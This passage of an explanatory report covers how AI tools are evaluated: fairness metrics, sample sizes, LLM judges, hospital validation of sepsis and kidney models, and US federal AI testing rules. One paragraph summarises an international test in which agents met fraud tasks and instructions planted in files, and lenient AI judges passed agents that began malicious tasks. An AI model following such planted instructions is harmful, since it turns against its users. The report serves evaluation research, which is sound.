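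Several critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* point out that real groups, unlike rooms, have histories. Lazar and Stone, for example, consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved for that group without making its other predictions unreasonably worse. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen questions whether even calibration is necessary for fairness. He argues that people don't think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfair, and he finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

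The argument for equal false positive rates is that someone in group A who filled in the form correctly has done nothing to deserve a higher risk of delay than someone in group B who did the same. Chouldechova estimates the resulting difference in harm by multiplying the gap in false positive rates by the harm caused by a flag. If a flag delays payment by ten days, people with sound applications wait an extra two days on average in group A and about half a day in group B.

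Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that fairness means giving equal weight to the risk and harm of errors in each group. If a week without money does more harm in group A, the agency should require stronger evidence before it flags someone in that group. But Hedden acknowledges that using separate thresholds for different groups may also be unfair.

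Equal sensitivity matters most when being flagged leads to help. If the agency used the tool to find people who had claimed less than they were owed, missing someone would be the serious error, and a wrong flag would do the applicant little harm.

The agency could also require the tool to flag the same share of each group. At present it flags 35% of group A and about 12% of group B. This measure is unpopular among researchers because even a perfect tool fails it when the groups have different rates of faulty applications. But the agency can calculate it without knowing which applications were faulty. This makes it a useful warning sign when the records are doubtful, for instance because caseworkers used to check group A more closely and found more errors there as a result.

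For a tool that can leave an entitled person short of rent, the false positive rate probably deserves the most weight. The programme head might cap this rate at 8% in every group and require at least half of all flags to be correct, while allowing sensitivity to differ between groups. The record should give the reasons for these limits and name the person who accepted the gaps they allow. It must also list the subgroups, because groups with equal overall rates can still differ when their subgroups are compared. In the COMPAS data, Black and white defendants charged with minor offences had different false positive rates even when they had few previous offences.

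The current tool would fail the 8% limit in group A. The evaluation team should first ask the software company whether better information could separate sound from faulty applications in that group. Unlike changing the threshold, making the tool more accurate can reduce wrong flags without missing more errors.

### How many cases a verdict needs

The 20% false positive rate in group A comes from 700 sound applications. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate r measured on n cases is 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), which here is about three percentage points either way. Suppose 40 of these applicants had recently left temporary accommodation and the tool wrongly flagged eight of them. The rate is again 20%, but a method suited to small samples gives a range from about 10% to 35%. The tool could be treating people who recently left temporary accommodation better than the rest of group A, or much worse.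 To halve the margin, the team would need about four times as many cases.

The usual formula for the margin of error fails badly in small samples. If the tool wrongly flagged none of 20 applicants, the formula would give a margin of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases and recommends Bayesian intervals, among other alternatives. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but test questions for language models often aren't.

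Even a sample of several hundred patients can include very few from some subgroups. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of a model for acute kidney injury. A random sample of 511 patients from its dataset would include about 370 white patients but only 40 Black and 13 Asian patients.

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) replace fixed limits on the gap between groups with a statistical test, because fixed limits treat a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. They also calculate when a group is too small for the test to detect a disadvantage. If a system turns down 30% of people overall, at least six people in a group of ten must be refused before the test detects one. If the system turns down 90%, a group needs at least 35 members, all refused.

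Such a test can therefore clear a tool merely because there were too few cases. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted the same disparity in subgroups of different sizes and detected it in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five people and 95% when it had 120. It recommends calling an undersized subgroup "unresolved" and looking for other kinds of evidence, such as which features the tool uses. For the recent movers, learning that a change of address triggers the flag would be more useful than a slightly larger sample.

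Testing many subgroups makes false alarms more likely. If 20 independent subgroups have no real disparities and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, corrects for multiple comparisons. It also flags groups that are too small instead of testing them, and warns that a result from too little data is not evidence that no disparity exists.

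A test without any failures needs similar care. Suppose the agency runs a chatbot 300 times and it never reveals another applicant's data. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the agency can't rule out a rate of about 1% with 95% confidence, and at 10,000 conversations a month that rate would mean 100 leaks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains the rule of three, a shortcut medical researchers use for this calculation. After n cases without an event, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is roughly 3/n.

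The agency would need about 2,995 error-free cases to bring this limit below one in 1,000, according to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026). The cases must also be independent, so several pages from one bank statement would not count as separate cases, nor would 300 rewordings of the same question to a chatbot.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that critics underestimate how informative a clean result, one with no harmful outputs, is when failures are common, and that developers overestimate it when failures are rare. She compares the hypothesis that a model produces harmful output at a certain rate with the hypothesis that it does so half as often. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public test set, cuts the odds of that rate about 14-fold. If the higher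 rate is 0.1%, the odds fall by less than a quarter. If it is below about one in 70,000, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts would not halve the odds.

Testers can learn more from each attempt by choosing attacks that separate safe from unsafe models. If an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to reduce the odds as much at a harm rate of 0.1%. An attack that works equally often on both kinds of model provides no evidence, however high its success rate. Her percentages are illustrative, and testers seldom know how often an attack would work on a safe model.

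The margin of error also depends on what is being estimated. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a larger margin because the test includes only a sample of that population. Two models can differ clearly on a fixed test without evidence that either would do better on new questions. The benefits agency wants to know how a model will perform on future applications, so it needs the larger margin.

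### Scoring risks

An error rate doesn't show how much harm each error does. The failure analysis that Raji and colleagues recommend usually identifies more possible harms than a team can deal with at once, so the team has to rank them. The criteria are severity (how bad the harm is for the person affected), likelihood (how often it will happen) and reversibility (how fully someone can undo it). The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*, non-binding guidance on the risks AI poses to human rights, adds scope.

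Many organisations score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply them. This can rank risks wrongly because the scores only put harms in order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose the agency rates a week's delay as 2 for severity and 4 for likelihood, which makes 8, and an eviction after a long delay as 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood, which makes 5. The delay gets the higher score. But if a delay affects one applicant in ten, an eviction affects one in 1,000, and the agency thinks an eviction is 1,000 times as bad, the expected harm from evictions is ten times as great.

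Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems with such scoring and proposes using actual quantities instead. One of his examples compares a fuel leak that spills an ounce five times an hour with one that spills ten pounds once a week. A US military standard rates the first leak medium and the second high, although the first loses more than 52 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

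Krisper's solution is harder to apply to AI tools because few people would agree on how many delayed payments equal an eviction. But the agency can still estimate likelihood as a real frequency, with a range, and describe severity in words. If it has seen no failures in 300 trials, it should rank the risk using the upper limit of 1%, not zero. Reversibility works better as a separate rule than as a third number to multiply, because a low likelihood score could cancel out a high score for permanence. The agency might require a human check before any action that could cause harm it can't undo, however unlikely.

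### Grading tools that write text

The measures so far require someone to judge whether each output is right. This is harder if the tool writes letters asking applicants for more evidence. Two good letters may share hardly a sentence, so graders need a rubric, a list of criteria for judging any letter. They might check whether the letter gives the correct reason for the request, names the documents needed, states the right deadline and avoids suggesting fraud. Graders can answer separate yes-or-no questions like these more consistently than they can give a single mark for quality.

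Two people should first grade the same letters independently. If they often disagree, the rubric is probably unclear. But raw agreement can be misleading. If each grader fails five letters out of 100 and only one letter is on both lists, they agree on 92 letters. Two people who each failed five letters at random would agree on about 90.5. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (92 − 90.5)/(100 − 90.5), or about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), kappa was 0 for some measures despite high raw agreement, because one rater had given every response the same label. Evaluators should therefore examine the disagreements as well as kappa.

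Because people grade slowly, many teams give the rubric to a language model and use it as the judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists several known faults of such judges. They tend to favour their own text, and the order of two answers can affect their verdict.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the largest publicly reported international test of judges on agents. It involved government AI institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission. Two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, involving fraud or the leakage of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others a harmless request led the agent to a file containing harmful instructions, or left out something the agent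 needed to know to act safely. The tools were simulated, so no agent could send real money or data.

Two other models then judged each agent's complete record, including its reasoning, tool use and final answer. Human annotators labelled the same records as pass or fail. The organisers kept the models' verdicts off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing the annotators. Depending on the language, the larger model's verdicts differed from the human labels on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the smaller model's on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

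The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, although both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. One task was for an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified it as harmless. In other cases an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. Humans failed the agent for partly complying, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished the task. One judge noted that the agent had started the task but still recorded an outright refusal.

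These figures are rough. Each combination of model and language was run only once, and a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Some translated tools didn't work properly. The human annotators disagreed about what counted as harm, for example whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be defensible readings of an unclear rule. Even so, disagreement on a quarter of tasks would be too much for a judge that decided on its own whether to release an agent.

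AI judges do better on narrower questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which checks responses for specific violations, kappa was 0.71 between the judge and humans and 0.76 between pairs of humans. The gap was wider in *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, where kappa was 0.64 and 0.69 between the judge and two reviewers but 0.82 between the reviewers. The judge's main fault was again leniency.

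Results also vary by criterion. A model judge in *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, reached a kappa of 0.92 on whether claims were faithful to the evidence but 0.67 on quality. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) dropped one criterion from its official measures after agreement on it was 0.48. An agency could likewise let the model check deadlines and have people judge whether a letter is considerate.

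A judge that agrees with itself or with other judges may still be wrong. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, one judge gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of items, but agreement between two other judges, measured by kappa, was only 0.75. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric without human labels made judges agree more with each other but not with people. It cites other work in which including representative examples and using a separate request for each criterion tended to help, while more complicated rubrics reduced agreement.

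A team can correct for a judge's errors if it knows how often they occur. Suppose 700 of 1,000 letters are good. The judge passes 95% of the good letters, or 665, but also 40% of the 300 bad ones, or 120, so it reports a pass rate of 78.5% when the true figure is 70%. If people grade a random sample of the letters, the team can estimate both rates and compute the true pass rate as (78.5 − 40)/(95 − 40), which gives 70%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out this kind of correction and adds a margin of error that accounts for uncertainty in both the full test and the human-graded sample.

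The correction may not carry over to the next version of the tool. A new version might write more fluent letters with the same factual mistakes, and the judge might then pass more of the bad ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for different models without justification, because even a small remaining bias can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied models. When the software company sends an update, the agency's staff should therefore grade a fresh sample of letters by hand before they trust a result from the judge that the new version is better.

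## Hospitals test tools on their own patients, from 2021

A hospital that buys an AI tool is in much the same position as the benefits agency, because the developer's accuracy figures come from patients elsewhere. The best-known example is a tool that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, offered a model that scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes. By 2021, 170 customers were using it in hundreds of hospitals.

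### The Epic sepsis model

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They reviewed 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, about 7%. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the team ignored any score the model produced after a clinician had intervened, because a warning at that point comes too late to help.

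Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which describes how well a tool ranks people by risk. It is the chance that the tool gave a random patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a random patient who didn't, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible alert threshold. Epic's own documents put the AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

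The number of alerts a ward gets depends on the threshold, so it can't be read off the AUC. At a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of them. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%, and the model missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, or 67% of all cases. The model still beat chance, since alerts on a random 18% of stays would have caught 18% of the cases. But clinicians were already treating most of the 843. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to look into about 38 alerts to find one patient whom the model could have helped.

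Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. The company also said that the model would probably have kept the 183 patients from being missed, according to a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have caught even fewer than a third of the cases. Changing the threshold also could not have raised the AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds.

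Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases partly from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong under its own definition. But a model built this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, and hospitals wanted help with the cases clinicians overlook. In University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), researchers suspected that some of the model's inputs, including antibiotic orders, reflected what doctors already believed. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection, so a model that uses the order can appear accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

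The original model also performed poorly at some sites other than Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. The model's performance also varied between nine hospitals in a comparison of more than 800,000 patient encounters, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

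### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that development began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so criticism from that study can't have been the original reason for the new model. Epic adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on organ dysfunction and suspected infection. It also changed the type of model and let each hospital train it on local records. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, reports that Epic urged customers to do this training.

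Some of the Michigan researchers took part in the follow-up, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It examined 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had first adjusted the new model to their own patients. The new model outperformed the original on every measure at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers found the alert threshold at which the model caught 60% of each site's sepsis cases.

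| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. A hospital also can't work out its alert burden from another hospital's AUC. MetroHealth had the best AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among MetroHealth's patients.

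Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count yet. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there at the chosen threshold from 60% to about 42%.

False alarms also remained common. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

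Wong and colleagues tested the model while clinicians were already using it, which may have made it look better than it was. Under their definition, a patient counted as having sepsis only if someone ordered antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and so help the patient meet the definition. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions without showing clinicians the alerts, but the hospitals depended on the alerts and couldn't turn them off. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

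### A silent trial in Toronto

It is easier to get a clean result from a silent trial, before anyone relies on the tool. The usual steps are:

1. Use old cases to choose the alert threshold, and write down what would count as success.
2. Connect the tool to the data it would receive in practice, as that data arrives.
3. Have a separate team record each prediction at the time, while clinicians treat patients as usual without seeing it.
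4. Wait for the outcomes, then compare them with the predictions, overall and for each subgroup.
5. If the results are poor, find the cause, correct it and run the trial again on new patients.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model analysed ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by poor urine drainage. Many cases clear up by themselves, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery. To identify those children, doctors repeat the ultrasound every few months, often for years, and may order tests using catheters and radioactive tracers. A reliable prediction from the first scans could spare some children those tests and bring others to surgery sooner.

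The team trained the model on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients and held back a random fifth for testing. It aimed for a sensitivity of 90%, because a missed obstruction would be especially harmful. The first silent trial ran from August to December 2020 and covered 523 scans.

| Model and test data | AUC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, held-back old scans | 0.90 | 92% | 31% |
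| Original model, first silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| Age and side of the body added | 0.51 | 100% | 100% |
| Age and side added, image files converted | 0.85 | 98% | 68% |
| Retrained on old and new scans, second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 46% |

On live cases the model classified every kidney as obstructed. Judged by sensitivity alone, it appeared to have improved, from 92% to 100%. Its output was hidden, so no child had an unnecessary test because of the errors.

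The team considered three possible explanations. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and adjustment. The first two differences were statistically significant and medically plausible, so the team gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, but the AUC barely changed. The main cause was the file format. The old scans were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and putting the new ones through the same preparation made no difference until the researchers also saved them as JPEGs and reloaded them. The AUC then rose to 0.85, or 0.84 for a version that used only the images.

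No test on the archive could have exposed this fault, because all the archive's images were in the old format. A team that settled for the first reasonable explanation, the difference in age, might have spent months collecting scans of younger infants.

The researchers then retrained the model on both sets of scans and ran a second silent trial on 711 new ones. The AUC held up at 0.91. Even so, the model wrongly flagged 46% of the unobstructed kidneys, and only about one flag in five was correct. That error rate may be acceptable if a flag leads to further examination, but such flags would be a poor basis for sending a child to surgery.

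The sample was also smaller than it appears, because the 75 obstructed scans in the second trial came from 28 patients and Kwong and colleagues treated repeated scans of the same child as independent. The team checked subgroups by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal area, and sensitivity was at least 95% in every subgroup where they could calculate it. For girls it was 100%, but this was based on only six scans, so the true figure could be as low as about 61%. False positives were more common for swelling on the left side (52%) than on the right (40%).

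In the trial, a new user could get a prediction in under a minute. Of 44 families who filled in a questionnaire, 68% supported the use of AI in their child's care, and some of the others feared that it would replace their contact with the doctor. The team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, but that depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes, and more data from the same clinic would not solve this problem.

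### What happens when clinicians see the output

A silent trial can't show how clinicians would respond to the output. One danger is automation bias, in which they trust the tool over their own better judgement. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on medical AI after development, cites a probable case in a radiology department. It also describes a study in which help from a language model improved the average performance of people reading brain scans but led them to change some correct answers to wrong ones. Such an average gain could hide serious harm to a few patients.

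Even a tool that clinicians use sensibly may not help patients, for example if its warnings come after treatment has started. *AI as an intervention* argues that AI tools should be judged as medical interventions, by their effect on patients. A silent trial can measure how the model behaves in new conditions, but measuring its effect on patients ideally takes a randomised trial, which randomly assigns them to care with or without the tool. Such evidence is rare. By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI, and researchers had evaluated three of them for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). Only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial.

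Silent trials are also usually too short for diseases that take time to confirm. In Greater Manchester, seven National Health Service (NHS) trusts ran a chest X-ray tool silently for two months in 2024 to decide which of the 124 abnormalities it detects should move a patient up the queue. Two months was too short to establish which of the 13,802 patients had cancer. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the tool's sensitivity on 1,282 earlier patients with confirmed lung cancer, and used the silent trial to estimate how many people would be moved up the queue.

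With 18 abnormalities on the list, the tool prioritised 91% of the cancers and 11% of all the X-rays. With 41, it prioritised 97% of the cancers but 38% of the X-rays. The clinicians settled on 32, which gave 96% and 22%. This is a good use of a silent trial, because it showed the trade-off between missing cancers and lengthening the urgent queue. But the sensitivity figures are probably too high for cancers in general, because the team included only cancers where the original radiologist had reported something abnormal, and it scored the lists on the same patients it had used to draw them up. Some of the authors worked for the tool's supplier.

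Hospitals design silent trials very differently. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises an international review that found no formal guidelines for them. Some teams reported measures of no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. The review is part of CANAIRI, which McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) describe in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* as a collaboration to support local evaluation. McCradden would like silent trials to become mandatory before a hospital adopts an AI tool. This requirement would be easier to defend once there is a standard for a good trial.

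After the tool goes live, its success can distort measurements of its accuracy. If it correctly warns about 100 patients and prompt treatment prevents sepsis in 40 of them, the records will show 60 correct alerts and 40 false alarms. A model retrained on those records will learn that patients like those 40 are safe. El Arab and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues that demonstrates this effect and shows that monitoring designed to account for it can prevent harmful retraining.

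Accuracy figures can miss other faults. One study in the review found that a model's predicted risks drifted from the true rates while it still ranked patients about as well as before. Another hospital team tracked images that never reached the tool because of a routing fault. The accuracy calculation leaves out such images, so the team had to count them separately. In response, it changed the routing rules and eventually replaced a model.

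There is little published evidence on monitoring. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 papers and found 18 that qualified, only a few of which followed a tool in live use. Most of the 18 came from rich countries, and radiology was overrepresented. The review left out hospitals' internal reports and regulators' databases, so hospitals may well be monitoring more than they publish.

### How many hospitals test

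Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed 2023 survey answers from 2,425 US hospitals. Among those that used predictive models, 61% said they had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% said they had tested them for bias. Wong and colleagues cite this work as evidence that health systems often adopt such tools without checking them internally.

In the next round of the survey, in 2024, 71% of hospitals that used predictive AI had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% in 2023, and 57% had done so for bias, up from 44%. The 2023 figures are close to those from Nong and colleagues. The 2024 shares that had evaluated at least a few models were higher, at 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% had monitored or evaluated at least a few after introducing them. Comparing this 82% with the earlier 61% would therefore overstate the progress.

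The hospitals were describing their own work, and only about half of those invited replied. In 2024, 15% of the users didn't know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether it had tested for bias. A hospital that answered "yes" could have run a silent trial or only looked over a few dozen cases. More recent work by Hwang and colleagues, which El Arab and colleagues cite, also found large differences in how hospitals evaluate and monitor these tools.

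These differences are partly related to hospitals' size and finances. In 2024, 96% of hospitals with more than 400 beds used predictive AI, compared with 59% of those with fewer than 100. Among members of a hospital group, 86% used it, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Among hospitals that used it, those that were larger, urban or group-owned were more likely to test it locally, and Nong and colleagues found that those with high operating margins were too. Four in five hospitals using predictive AI had a model from the company that supplied their patient record system, so a small hospital can get a model without hiring anyone able to check it.

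A silent trial needs people who understand the model, somewhere to store the data, a senior clinician who can secure funding, and enough patients. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within ten percentage points, a hospital needs around 92 cases of sepsis. A hospital that sees three cases a month would take two and a half years to reach that number, and Epic might have released another version by then. If silent trials became compulsory without outside help, some small hospitals would probably have to stop using the tools.

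Hospitals would reduce the cost of testing by sharing the work. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study used the same definitions and analysis, but each ran the analysis on its own records. They pooled only the results, so no patient data left any site. A group of small hospitals could do the same and share one statistician. The Manchester team offers free use of the spreadsheet it used to compare lists of abnormalities, though each supplier's tool needs its own setup.

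However, pooled figures from ten hospitals could easily hide one that sends its images in the wrong format. Each hospital would still have to check that its own data reaches the tool correctly and choose its own threshold, but this would take far fewer cases than a full validation.

### Corrections approved in advance

Hospitals can find faults in a purchased tool but usually can't fix them, and the developer may not be free to fix them quickly either. In the US, a company that sells AI software as a medical device normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

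The company submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make and the protocol for each one, including the data, the retraining method, the tests, the pass marks and how the company will inform users. It also includes an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, separately and together. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

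Suppose a company sold the Toronto model and expected hospitals to send images in new formats. In its plan, the company could promise to test each retrained version on scans from three hospitals that had supplied no training data, and to release it only if sensitivity was at least 95% and the false positive rate had not risen. It would have committed to these criteria before seeing any results, much as the benefits agency did with its own.

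A plan can cover only the changes the company foresees. The Toronto researchers didn't know that the file format mattered until they had tried two other explanations, and a company in their position would have had no plan for it. Under the protocol, the company also tests the update on data it chooses, but a hospital needs to know how the update works on the hospital's own data. Hospitals should therefore ask for notice of every update, keep the cases from their silent trial and rerun them on the new version before clinicians see its output.

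## Public agencies make testing a condition of use, from 2024

Hospitals have mostly tested AI tools voluntarily. US federal agencies have had less choice since March 2024, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10. The memo required agencies to test AI that affects people's rights or safety before using it, and to monitor it afterwards. On 3 April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memo with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which urges agencies to adopt AI faster but keeps most of the safeguards.

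*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) compares M-24-10 with M-25-21. Both require realistic tests before use, a written impact assessment, an independent reviewer inside the agency and monitoring after release. M-24-10 was a little more specific about testing, since it told agencies to follow best practices in the relevant field where these existed. It also had separate categories for tools that affect rights and tools that affect safety, which M-25-21 merges into "high-impact AI".

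### Which tools count as high-impact

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects matters such as civil rights, health, safety, or access to housing, credit, jobs and government services. A tool can qualify even if a person makes the final decision. OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, law enforcement risk assessments of individuals, decisions on benefits and detection of benefit fraud. The minimum practices do not apply to intelligence agencies, and the memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems.

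If the housing-benefit agency were a US federal body, its tool would probably fall under the presumption. The agency could still argue that a flag only prompts a caseworker to look at an application, so it isn't a principal basis for any decision. That argument would be weak, because the flag delays the payment, but an agency has a strong incentive to make it, since a tool outside the category is exempt from all the minimum practices. An official who concludes that the flag isn't a principal basis must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary.

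### The seven minimum practices

| Practice | What M-25-21 requires | In the benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and a plan to reduce risks | Run the tool on rechecked applications, including those that arrived on paper |
| Impact assessment | A record of purpose, data quality, effects on rights and privacy, costs, independent review and plans for reassessment, signed by whoever accepts the risk | The senior official signs after reading the reviewer's comments |
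| Monitoring | Tests and periodic human review, to detect changes in the tool, its data or its use | Keep checking a random sample of unflagged applications |
| Training | Regular training and assessment of the people who operate the tool | Teach caseworkers how often flags are wrong |
| Human oversight | Suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | Let the service manager pause the flags |
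| Appeals | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Let a delayed applicant ask for an immediate check |
| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, and use of those comments in decisions | Ask the housing charity what its clients experience |

The independent reviewer must work for the agency but must not have helped develop the tool. This requirement is weaker than effective challenge in banking, because the memorandum doesn't explicitly give the reviewer power to block a tool. It does require the agency to record the reviewer's comments and show them to the person accepting the risk, so that person can't later claim to have been unaware of them.

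An agency that buys a tool may have no access to its source code, model or data. OMB still requires a test, for example by "querying the AI service and observing the outputs" or by "providing evaluation data to the vendor and obtaining results". The first method is safer because a vendor that receives the test cases could adjust its tool to do well on them. An agency using the second method should therefore keep the correct answers to itself and use fresh cases each time. The memorandum's advice on procurement, reproduced in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), encourages agencies to make sure that vendors do not train their systems on the test data.

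A contract can rule out even this kind of testing. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that was about to license a generative AI product under terms forbidding any "test or review" of it. The school had the clause removed at the last minute. In a federal contract, such a clause would conflict with OMB's companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, which requires contracts to allow regular monitoring and evaluation.

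### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified them. The agency must still follow the practices where practicable and, where possible, let people opt in or out with enough notice to make an informed choice. The exemption makes some sense because an agency can't fully document a tool's real-world performance before anyone has used it, but a pilot is also the first stage at which a faulty tool can hurt someone.

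British police have stricter advice. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* (2025) tells forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much testing it has already had. Officers may then try it on live data, but its output must not affect members of the public. The force must lock the tool before each live test so that it doesn't change partway through. A chief constable must approve deployment. For a tool that officers use, these live tests amount to a silent trial, and a US agency could require the same before it certifies a pilot.

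A Chief AI Officer can also waive a practice for a particular tool. The officer must first conclude, from a written risk assessment, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

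OMB gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the practices. An agency must stop using any high-impact tool that does not comply. It must also have a plan for suspending a tool that performs badly, and must stop using the tool altogether if it can't adequately reduce the risks.

### What agencies had done by April 2026

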